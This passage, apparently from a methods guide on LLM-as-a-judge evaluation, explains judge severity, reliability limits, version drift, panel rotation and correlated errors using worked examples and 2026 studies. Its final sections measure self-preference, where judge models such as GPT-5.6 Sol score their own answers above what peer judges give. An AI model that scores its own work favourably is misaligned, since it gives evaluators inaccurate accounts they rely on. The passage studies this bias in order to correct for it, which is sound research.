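| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.34–0.43 | 34–37% | 8.3–8.6 |
| Nottingham | 0.43–0.46 | 48–57% | 5.1–5.9 |

The models matched the human degree class about half the time on average, but this is a weak result because a marker who gave every assignment 65 would also have matched it often. That marker would have matched 53% of the test assignments at Cambridge, the share with human marks in the 60s, and 36% at Manchester Metropolitan, about as often as the models did. The correlations show that the models could distinguish better assignments from worse ones to some extent, which that marker could not do.

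Nottingham and Cambridge had similar errors, but the correlation was lower at Nottingham. The human marks there had a standard deviation of 7.0, compared with 9.0 at Cambridge, so range restriction is probably part of the reason.

All three models pulled marks towards the middle. The standard deviation of their marks was 46% to 83% of that of the human marks, depending on the model and university. On average, the models gave assignments that people had marked below 50 11.6 points more than people did, and gave those with Firsts 11.9 points fewer.

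Some of this would happen with any imperfect marker. A very high human mark is partly luck, so a second marker would usually give a lower one. Corsi and colleagues also chose the prompts that gave the smallest squared errors, which may have favoured marks near the middle. But the narrow spread still matters to anyone who reads the marks as grades, and it can't be detected from r, because squeezing scores towards the middle by the same factor leaves r unchanged.

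After Claude's average mark was corrected, stretching its marks to match the human spread improved its weighted kappa from 0.46 to 0.49 but worsened its mean absolute error from 6.7 to 7.6 points. The stretching enlarged Claude's errors along with the real differences between assignments. Researchers should choose their main measure before they see the results, because the same judge could look better or worse if they try several corrections and report only the measure that improved.

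### Testing whether the judge could replace an expert

The value of r does not show whether a judge is good enough to use instead of another expert. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test for this. It needs at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 answers.

The test leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the judge or that expert is closer to the remaining experts. For scores, distance is the root mean squared difference. Suppose three experts score an answer 6, 7 and 8, and the judge gives it 7. With the third expert left out, the remaining scores are 6 and 7. The judge's distance from them is √((1² + 0²)/2), or 0.71, and the third expert's is √((2² + 1²)/2), or 1.58, so the judge wins this comparison. With the second expert left out, the judge and that expert are equally close, which counts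 as a win for both.

Over all the answers, this gives two rates for each expert: how often the judge was at least as close as the expert, and how often the expert was at least as close as the judge. The judge beats the expert if

judge's rate > expert's rate − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the fact that experts cost more, so a judge can be slightly worse than an expert and still be the better choice. After a correction for testing several experts at once, the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

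This test is stricter than requiring a high r. A judge that always scored 2 points too high could have an r of 0.90 and still lose to most experts, because the test measures distance in points. The judge's result must also be statistically significant. Suppose the judge is closer than an expert on 18 of 40 answers, the expert is closer on 15, and they tie on 7. Ties count for both, so the judge's rate is 25/40, or 0.625, and the expert's is 22/40, or 0.55. Even with ε set to 0.1, the p-value is about 0.12, so the judge hasn't beaten this expert by the usual standard of 0.05.

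The test can also be too easy. If the experts disagree widely, each will be far from the others, so a judge that gives scores near the middle can beat them all. A large ε also makes passing easier, so the makers should set it in advance and report it. Calderon and colleagues found that at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets, but they tried each model with several prompting techniques, which gave the models many chances to pass.

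*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people rated different items. It repeatedly draws a panel of human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's rating, and checks whether the mixed panel agrees about as well as the all-human panel. In trials with 18 models on 20 datasets, the models passed in about half the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

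The makers of the invented benchmark can't run the original test, because they have only two experts and 40 answers. They would need a third expert and at least ten more answers. Until then, they can report how closely the judge agrees with their experts, but they have no basis for claiming that it could replace an expert.

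## Comparing scores across judges and judge versions

The experts scored only 40 answers, but other model judges can score all 1,000 at little cost. Comparing the judges' scores shows how much of the published ranking depends on the choice of judge. It can't show which judge is right, because several judges may make the same mistake.

### Rescoring the saved answers

The makers of the invented benchmark pick two more judges from two developers other than the main judge's. Both judges score the saved answers with the same prompt, rubric and reference answers as before.

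| Candidate | Main judge (same model as A) | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.9 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| B | 7.7 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| C | 7.4 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| D | 6.8 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| E | 6.1 | 5.3 | 7.5 |

The makers compare averages, rankings and individual scores separately, because judges can agree on one of these and disagree on the others.

The averages show each judge's severity, its general tendency to score lower or higher than a reference:

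severity = reference average − judge's average

Over candidates B to E, the main judge averages 7.0, Judge 2 averages 6.3 and Judge 3 averages 8.0. Relative to the main judge, Judge 2's severity is 0.7 and Judge 3's is −1.0, so Judge 3 is lenient. The makers leave out A because a judge that scored its own answers too high would look more lenient than it is. *AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) also excludes a judge's own answers when measuring generosity, the opposite of severity.

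The rankings differ only at the top, where both new judges put B ahead of A. The size of the gaps also depends on the judge. B leads E by 1.8 points under Judge 2 but by only 0.9 under Judge 3, so a claim that B beats E by a particular margin needs more support than a claim that B beats E at all.

Two judges can also give a candidate the same average while disagreeing about its answers. If one judge scores two answers 9 and 5 and another scores them 5 and 9, both average 7. The makers therefore correlate the judges' scores over all the answers. In the study by Margalit and colleagues, 12 models scored each other's answers to 420 questions, and the correlation between two judges' scores averaged 0.61.

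Simple averages measure severity fairly only if the judges scored the same answers. Otherwise, a judge that happened to get the worst answers would look severe. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, use a statistical model that can cope with missing scores:

expected score = a(θ − b) + γ

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, a is how sharply the problem separates strong candidates from weak ones, and γ is the judge's leniency. The scores are on a logit scale, which stretches differences near zero and full marks. This model is unnecessary for the invented benchmark, because all three judges scored every answer.

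### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured severity on a much larger scale. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored each of its essays three times.

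On the Portuguese essays, which people had marked from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B gave scores that averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores that averaged 189 points below them. Yet every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56. Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick had the same correlation, 0.53, although their average scores were about 150 points apart.

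The human marks came from online correction services, so they are an imperfect standard for the claim that 11 of the 12 judges were too severe, but this doesn't affect the 219-point spread among the judges. On the English essays, the averages of two trained human markers differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than two people, but the standard deviation of the judges' severities was also 8 to 15 times what the two markers' difference implies.

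A judge's severity can have serious consequences when a score has to pass a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, the judge Nova Lite failed 56% of all the Portuguese essays even though their human marks were high enough to pass. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety in chatbots, found a similar problem with three frontier judges. Claude failed 30.8% of replies to users in crisis, while Gemini failed only 9.7% of the same replies.

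A judge's severity also doesn't carry over reliably to another task. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of five judges on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judges with human experts. On average, four were too lenient by 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 was too strict by 1.1 points. Even GPT-5.4 was typically about 10 points away from the experts, but its errors in opposite directions cancelled in the average.

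Rewording the rubric can also change how severe judges are relative to one another. When Sunkavalli paraphrased it, the order of the judges from lenient to severe stayed nearly the same for Portuguese essays but changed considerably for English ones. The makers therefore need to measure the judges' severity on their own questions with their own prompt.

### Repeat runs and different judges

Sunkavalli also divided the variance of the Portuguese scores into its sources:

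| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% |
| Judges' general severity | 16.7% |
| Judges' reactions to particular essays | 14.3% |
| Judges' reactions to particular topics | 1.0% |
| Repeat runs of the same judge | 7.8% |

Even an unlimited number of repeat runs would remove only 7.8% of the variance. About 32% comes from differences between judges, which repeat runs of a single judge can't average out.

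Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, found an even larger gap between the two kinds of variation. Their judges scored emotional support conversations from 1 to 10. Across 2,565 combinations, the mean spread was 0.095 between runs of one judge and 1.439 between judges, about 15 times as much. The two spreads were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05), so a judge's consistency on a conversation barely predicted whether other judges would agree with it.

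Some of the spread between judges is probably due to some judges being stricter than others, which wouldn't change a ranking. Some also came from a vague rubric. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the rubric so that judges could count specific features, the spread between strong judges fell by 85%, though a weak judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, hardly improved.

### What limits a single judge

The makers of a ranking need to separate a judge's severity from its reactions to particular candidates. Anand does this by treating each score as a sum of effects. The table uses "candidate" where Anand uses "system".

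| Effect | Meaning | Error when comparing candidates? |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Some candidates are better | No, this is what the benchmark measures |
| Question | Some questions get lower scores | No, it cancels |
| Judge | Some judges are more severe | No, it cancels |
| Question × judge | A judge is severe on certain questions | No, it cancels |
| Candidate × question | A candidate is better at certain questions | Yes |
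| Candidate × judge | A judge scores certain candidates higher than other judges do | Yes |
| Candidate × question × judge | A judge reacts unusually to one answer | Yes |
| Noise | A judge's scores vary between runs | Yes |

When the same judges score all the candidates on the same questions, three of the effects raise or lower every candidate's score equally, so they cancel when candidates are compared. In the earlier formula from Zhu and colleagues, J includes severity, which cancels, as well as the candidate-by-judge effect. The uncertainty of about 0.7 points calculated from it therefore applies to a candidate's score and overstates the uncertainty in its rank.

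With n questions, k judges and r runs, the variance of the remaining error in a candidate's average is

error = CQ/n + CJ/k + CQJ/(nk) + N/(nkr)

The letters stand for the variances of the last four effects in the table: CQ for candidate by question, CJ for candidate by judge, CQJ for all three, and N for noise. If C is the variance between the candidates themselves, then

reliability = C/(C + error)

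Adding questions shrinks every term that contains n. The only term without n is CJ/k, so with unlimited questions and one judge

reliability = C/(C + CJ)

Adding questions cannot raise reliability above this limit. If C is 0.40 and CJ is 0.10, the limit for one judge is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. Averaging two judges halves CJ and raises the limit to 0.40/0.45, or 0.89.

Adding a second judge can raise reliability more than adding many questions. If CQ is 0.60, CQJ is 0.50 and N is 0.36, one judge scoring 200 questions once gives a reliability of 0.79, and ten times as many questions would raise it only to 0.80. Two judges scoring 100 questions each give 0.87 with the same total number of judgments as one judge scoring 200.

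The limit also applies to differences in points. Two candidates' averages have to differ by about

1.96 × √(2 × error)

before the makers can distinguish the difference from chance at the usual 95% level. With unlimited questions and a CJ of 0.10, this is 0.88 points for one judge and 0.62 for two. A's lead of 0.2 would need about 20 judges. This assumes that the makers want to know what judges in general would conclude. They would need far less evidence to show that one particular judge gives A higher scores.

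### Which judges to count

The size of the limit depends on which judges the makers would accept as alternatives. Anand used nine judges, including a deliberately weak model, an old model and a second copy of one judge served by another provider. The table gives the single-judge limit for all nine and for the six current judges left after excluding those three. Anand selected the screened questions because they separated systems well.

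| Questions | Nine judges | Six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Screened questions | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Researchers often treat 0.8 as good enough. With 30 MT-Bench questions, reaching 0.8 would take 25 judges from the wider group but only 5 current judges. The figure of 0.80 for MT-Bench is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.87. All these figures are for pointwise scoring with a general rubric. Pairwise comparison had a much higher limit of 0.99 in Anand's smaller test.

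The limit also depends on the candidates, because C is small when they are all close in quality. Anand estimates that one judge would put two neighbouring systems in the true top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and that using three judges would hardly reduce that rate.

Error bars that reflect only the choice of questions, and not the choice of judge, were 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow in Anand's data. Anand also calculated the best way to divide a fixed number of judgments per system among questions, judges and repeat runs. For MT-Bench, the best division of 120 judgments was 30 questions and four judges, and the best division of 1,080 was 108 questions and ten judges. A single run per judge was best for every total.

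Raising reliability doesn't raise accuracy by the same amount. On SummEval, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 on Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the share ordered in opposite ways.

### Rankings that survive a change of judge

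On several benchmarks, different judges ranked models in nearly the same order. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to students with challenging behaviour, compared three judges' rankings of 11 models and found rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. With 11 models, correlations that high still allow three or four swaps between neighbours in the ranking.

With five candidates, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the rank correlation to 0.90. In the invented benchmark, the main judge has that correlation with each of the other two judges. The judges disagree about the winner, yet a correlation of 0.90 would look reassuring. The makers should therefore report which candidates changed places as well as the correlation.

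The size of an effect can change between judges even when the ranking hardly does. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney et al., 2026) tested whether eight models encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 both scored each reply in the same 800 conversations from 0 to 3. Their rankings correlated at 0.98, which with eight models means that one pair of neighbours swapped places.

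| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.60 | 1.26 |
| Highest-scoring model's score relative to the lowest | 7.1 times | 2.4 times |
| Significant effects of matching user pressure | 22 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Sonnet gave a 0 to 52.4% of replies, while GPT-5.2 did so for only 8.9%. Adding the average difference between the judges, 0.66 points, to Sonnet's highest and lowest model scores would by itself reduce the ratio between those scores from 7.1 to about 2.1. Ratios between scores are therefore especially sensitive to how harshly a judge scores.

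But a constant difference between the judges' scores can't explain the missing significant effects, because it would cancel out when each test compared conversations with and without pressure from the user. GPT-5.2 seldom gave a 0 to conversations without pressure, which left less room for scores to rise under pressure. In 7 of the 24 tests, the two judges found effects in opposite directions. Singh and colleagues conclude that the order of the models is robust but the size of the effects depends on the judge.

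Patel and colleagues found the same pattern with five judges. The judges' leniency differed by up to 1.10 logits, or 8.2 percentage points in raw scores, yet the rank correlations between their ability estimates averaged 0.996. The gap in logits looks larger partly because the logit scale stretches differences near full marks. A score of 100% becomes 6.9 logits after a small adjustment, while 90% becomes 2.2, so judges that disagree about whether an answer is perfect can be far apart in logits.

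Severity can also explain most disagreements over pass-or-fail verdicts. On *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents, DeepSeek passed 8,110 of 9,874 checklist items and Qwen passed 8,691. They disagreed on 715 items, of which Qwen passed 648. Rankings based on verdicts from these two judges and an earlier one had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, likewise found that stricter judges changed the pass rates but not the order of the systems.

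### Rankings that change

These benchmarks mostly compared models that were far apart in quality. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) found that capable judges kept strong systems near the top and weak ones near the bottom, but the middle of the ranking was less stable.

Han (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found much larger changes. Five judges from three providers compared 4,000 pairs of answers that users of the website Chatbot Arena had voted on. The judges saw each pair in both orders. Kendall's tau between a judge's ranking of nine systems and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. A tau of 0.17 means that about 41% of the pairs of systems were in opposite orders, and 0.89 means about 6% were. The data didn't support Han's prediction that the rankings would remain stable.

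Pairwise comparison doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, despite the high limit in Anand's test, because Han's judges also compared answers in pairs. Anand compared every system with the same baseline and had only four judges, and perhaps none was as unusual as Han's worst. When two cheap judges reached the same conclusion, it was right more often than a single judge's, but only because the second judge filtered out one poor judge's mistakes. The poor judge and its partner agreed on a conclusion for only 35% of the comparisons.

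Agreement between judges also depends on the choice of questions. Ayyagari found that Kendall's tau between judges' rankings was 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval 2 but 0.42 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, although some candidate answers had been cut off, which may have affected this result.

In an audit of 12 judges, Sunkavalli ranked the judges by their weighted kappa with the human marks, then corrected each judge's severity to see whether the order changed. Sixteen pairs swapped places, but the result was null because the largest reversal was 0.029, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could have missed any reversal smaller than about 0.11. Since the ranking was of judges, not of the candidates they score, it gives no direct evidence about whether a benchmark's candidates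 would keep their places under another judge.

### Rotating the judges

Using several judges doesn't have to cost more than using one. CyclicJudge, a method from Zhu and colleagues, shuffles the questions and then assigns the first to judge 1, the second to judge 2 and so on, returning to judge 1 after the last judge. Without the shuffle, one judge might get all the mathematics questions.

Each judge then contributes equally to a candidate's average. The judges' offsets from the panel's average add up to zero, so a full rotation cancels them. For Llama 3.3 70B on 200 questions, this would reduce the uncertainty in its average from about 0.7 points with one randomly chosen judge to about 0.1. If the same judge scores all five candidates' answers to a question, its severity on that question also cancels in comparisons between candidates.

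The next table shows how often the top-ranked model on MT-Bench differed from the full panel's top choice, with five judgments per question.

| Method | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | 51% |
| A random judge scores each answer | 33% |
| All five judges score the same answer | 27% |
| Judges rotate over five different answers | 20% |

Rotation did better than having all five judges score one answer because it used the same number of judgments to cover more answers. On MindEval, a single judge disagreed with the panel about which model ranked first 20% of the time, while all three methods with several judges always agreed with the panel.

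Rotation cancels only each judge's average offset for a candidate. A judge may still react unusually to particular answers, and any error all the judges share stays in the result. A judge that favours its own answers still does so on its share of the questions. Because each answer gets only one score, the makers can't compare the judges on individual answers. They can fix this by having every judge score a common set, such as the 100 answers from the repeat-run test.

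### Judges that share mistakes

Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges on 1,000 items. By the formula used earlier for answers to the same question, these nine provide about as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

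Models from the same family are likely to share training data and methods, and therefore to make similar errors. In a separate test with five openly available judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between families as within them, after adjusting for how the judges used the scale. Using several judges from one family can therefore make a ranking look more settled than it is. Running the same model through a second provider adds almost no new information, since the two copies disagreed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different current models did.

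More disagreement doesn't by itself make a panel more accurate, and mixing model families didn't reduce the number of judges Anand needed for a given reliability. The main advantage of mixing families is that it can expose errors that one family shares, which repeated votes by one judge can't do. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated votes add little when their errors are correlated.

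### When the judge's version changes

A new version of a judge can differ from the old one as much as a judge from another developer does. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays:

| Change of judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
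| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its pupils' writing would have appeared to get 133 points worse even if its quality hadn't changed. The direction of the changes wasn't predictable, because Sonnet became more lenient in one update and more severe in the next.

Agreement with people also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change. A larger or newer model doesn't always agree better with people. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring sizes of Qwen 3 and successive releases of MiniMax's models, and found a robust gain in agreement only between the two smallest Qwen models.

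The makers should therefore pin the judge by requesting an exact dated version instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. They should also record the version and the scoring dates. In Anand's audit, only 38.8% of the papers with judged comparisons pinned a version by an automated count. A human coder with a looser standard counted 73% in a sample of 30 papers. Pinning doesn't remove run-to-run noise, as Ayyagari's results show, or guarantee that the model stays available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

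The makers can detect changes in the judge by regularly rescoring a fixed set of answers. Sunkavalli calculated that rescoring 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but that detecting the smallest change would take about 100 essays. The invented benchmark already has 100 test answers. If the run-to-run noise in each answer's score has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two runs' averages has a standard error of 0.6 × √2/√100, or 0.085 points. A shift of more than about 0.17 points, or two standard errors, would suggest that the judge has changed.

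*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new judge version on a fixed set of answers before using it. If only the average score has changed, evaluators can adjust the scores. If the order of the answers has changed, adjusting the whole scale can't restore it, so evaluators have to rescore everything with one version. If the new version no longer separates good answers from bad ones, they shouldn't use its scores.

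For the invented benchmark, rescoring all the answers is safer, even if only the average score seems to have changed. It takes just 1,000 judgments, and mixing judge versions could give some candidates a more lenient judge than others. The makers therefore keep every answer so they can rescore them all if the provider retires the judge.

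## Testing for self-preference with a table of judges and models

In the invented benchmark, the main judge is the same model as candidate A and ranks A first, while both judges from other developers rank B first. The main judge may favour its own answers, or A may be the best model. A table showing how each judge scores each candidate can help distinguish between these explanations.

### Two comparisons that mislead

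The main judge gives itself (A) an score of 7.9 and the other four candidates an average of 7.0. This gap isn't enough to establish self-preference, because a fair judge would also score A higher if its answers were better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) showed how misleading this comparison can be. Judges from four families of openly available models compared answers that models from the same families gave to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measured family preference rather than self-preference. The table shows each family's win rate under its own judge, counting ties as half a win. It also shows two differences in percentage points: that win rate minus the average the same judge gave the other families, and that win rate minus the average the other judges gave this family.

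| Family | Win rate under its own judge | Gap to other families, same judge | Gap to other judges, same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

Comparing different judges on the same family removes the effect of quality, and by this measure the Qwen and Yi judges show the same excess for their own families. Comparing families under the same judge makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge fair, because Qwen was the strongest family and Yi the weakest. The gap between a judge's own family and the others under that judge had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' estimated ability. The average excess was 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2.

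Comparing different judges' pointwise scores for the same candidate has a different problem, because judges differ in severity. The main judge's 7.9 for A looks generous next to Judge 2's 7.0 and harsh next to Judge 3's 8.3. Pairwise comparison avoids this because every judge awards the same number of wins. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, Llama 4 Maverick's apparent strong preference for itself came from its leniency towards all models. Maverick ranked itself last of 25 models, and after the study corrected for leniency, its score for its own family was slightly lower than expected.

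### Removing severity and quality together

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, remove both with one formula, in which the peers are the other judges:

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's average for others) − (peers' score for it − peers' average for others)

Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8.6 and the other candidates' answers 7.4 on average, while its peers give them 8.2 and 7.6. The gap is 1.2 points in the judge's scores and 0.6 in its peers' scores, so the excess is 0.6. The judge's severity doesn't affect this excess, because taking a point off every score leaves the gap unchanged. The candidate's quality doesn't affect it either, because a better candidate widens both gaps.

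In the invented benchmark, the main judge puts A 0.9 points above the average of the other models. Judge 2 puts it 0.7 above and Judge 3 puts it 0.3 above, so the peers' average gap is 0.5. The main judge's excess is therefore 0.4 points, twice A's lead over B.

The excess is 0.2 against Judge 2 alone and 0.6 against Judge 3 alone, largely because Judge 3 spreads its scores less widely than Judge 2. If the makers rescale each peer's scores so that B and E are 1.6 points apart, as they are under the main judge, the excess becomes about 0.3 against Judge 2 and 0.4 against Judge 3. Either figure would put B first. Without this adjustment, a strong model that spreads its scores widely can seem to favour itself when it doesn't.

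Some studies instead calculate a residual for every combination of judge and candidate:

residual = score − judge's average − candidate's average + overall average

For A under the main judge, this is 7.90 − 7.18 − 7.73 + 7.23, or about 0.2. The residual is smaller than the excess of 0.4 because the judge's high score for A also raises the averages in the formula. In a complete table with J judges and C candidates, the two measures are related by

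excess = residual × J/(J − 1) × C/(C − 1)

With three judges and five candidates, the multiplier is 3/2 × 5/4, or 1.875, so multiplying the residual by it gives 0.4 again. A residual from one paper and an excess from another therefore can't be compared directly, especially if the tables are small.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as their own judges

K-Bench consists of 178 requests that users sent to K-Dense Web, a platform for scientific work with AI agents. Each of nine models carried out every request, and three judges scored the results from 0 to 10 without seeing the models' names. Two of the judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models. The table gives the average scores for four of the nine.

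| Candidate | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Grok 4.5 as judge | Qwen 3.8 Max as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 8.01 | 8.20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.40 | 8.15 | 8.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.17 | 7.49 | 7.71 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.15 | 7.26 | 7.46 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90, lower than either peer's score for it (8.10 on average). It also gave the other eight candidates lower scores, averaging 5.06 compared with 6.09 from its peers. Its own scores therefore put it 2.84 points ahead of the other candidates, while its peers' scores put it 2.01 points ahead. The difference, 0.83 points, is its self-preference. The same calculation gives 0.11 for Grok 4.5.

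An excess of 0.83 is about twice the gap between first and second place. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first on the average of the three judges, although the other two judges both rank Claude Opus 5 first. Brueckner and colleagues therefore treat first place as unresolved, and recommend relying on judges that aren't candidates when the two orders differ.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were also each other's peers, so one judge's bias could affect the other's result. When the only peer is Qwen 3.8 Max, which was not a candidate, GPT-5.6 Sol still has a large excess (0.80), but Grok 4.5's small excess disappears (−0.06).

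The figure of 0.83 is probably an underestimate, because a harsh judge has less room to mark down candidates that already score near the bottom of the scale. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for Claude Opus 5 was 1.82 points below its peers' average, but its score for Gemma 4 31B, which its peers gave 3.98, was only 0.37 below. Including weak candidates therefore makes GPT-5.6 Sol look less severe than it was with strong ones. Its scores for the four strongest candidates from other developers were a mean of 1.53 points below its peers' average, while its score for itself was only 0.21 below, an excess of 1.32.

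### Tables in which every model favoured itself

In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models answer 300 questions about images under various conditions. All 11 models then judged whether each final answer matched a reference answer, producing 1.74 million judgments. Every model had a positive residual for its own answers, averaging 2.6 percentage points and ranging from 0.5 for Ministral 3 8B to 12.9 for Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the weakest model. If each sign were a coin flip, all 11 would be positive about once in 2,000 tries.

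However, a poor judge can produce a large residual without favouring itself. The models' average scores ranged from 33.4% to 62.9%. Suppose the weakest model, at 33.4%, can't tell right answers from wrong ones and passes every candidate equally often. If the average candidate scores about 48%, the weakest model's residual for itself will be about 15 points, because the other judges mark it down and it doesn't mark itself down. Strong models could also have positive residuals if they separate good candidates from bad ones more sharply than the average judge does. Some of the 12.9 points may therefore reflect poor judging. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ministral 3 8B was also one of the weakest models and had the smallest residual.

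*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with more capable models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. Ranking removes differences in severity between judges, because the places from first to eighth always have the same average. The study compared the place each judge gave its own answer with the average place the other seven judges gave it.

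All eight judges favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). In 200 simulated patient consultations, the difference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

### Studies that found no self-preference

*Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) tested a control layer meant to keep models calm when users provoke them. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 each replied with and without the layer, and all four models judged every reply on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (highly reactive). The table gives the average reduction in reactivity on 17 test items.

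| Model that replied | Opus 4.8 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

Sharma found no sign that judges inflated the results for their own replies. The residual method leads to the same conclusion. The residuals for the models' judgments of their own replies are 0.08 for GPT-5.5, −0.14 for Opus, 0.17 for Gemini and −0.07 for Grok, which average 0.01.

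But this table can't reveal most kinds of self-preference, because each figure is the difference between two sets of replies from the same model. If a judge scores all its own replies half a point too calm, the half point cancels. The null result therefore shows only that judges didn't overstate how much the layer improved their own replies. A judge that scored its own heated replies too low could make the improvement look smaller, because its calm replies were already near the bottom of the scale and had little room to go lower.

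The null result from Lin's exam study is more relevant because it comes from comparing scores for the answers themselves. The GPT-5.6 Luna judges gave Luna's answers 87.4% of full marks and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 88.6%. The Sonnet judges gave Luna's answers 86.1% and Sonnet's 86.4%. Luna's excess is therefore (87.4 − 88.6) − (86.1 − 86.4), or −0.9 percentage points, so there is no sign of self-preference.

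Sonnet's excess is also −0.9 points, because the formula always gives two judges the same result when they score only themselves and each other. If one had favoured itself and the other had underrated itself by the same amount, the result would have been zero. Scores this close to full marks also leave little room for a judge to raise its own.

*DistressBench* found no self-preference either. The largest residual for a judge's own family was 0.012, while the largest elsewhere in the table was 0.058. Comparing how a judge scores itself with how it scores other models is a useful check, because judges also favor or penalize answers for reasons unrelated to who wrote them.

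### Sample size, rubrics and the choice of judges

Small samples explain some of the null results. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 119 paired observations give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. With Gubernaut's 17 items, the difference would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations. Lin's 24 questions are also few, although repeated judging made the scores on them more precise. But sample size can't explain why K-Bench found a large excess for one of its two judges that were also candidates and almost none for the other, because it used the same 178 requests for both.

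A rubric doesn't reliably prevent self-preference. Ansari and colleagues had the judges rank the answers to 100 of their questions again without the rubric, and found self-preference both with and without it. K-Bench's rubric described the work that deserved 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol had an excess of 0.83.

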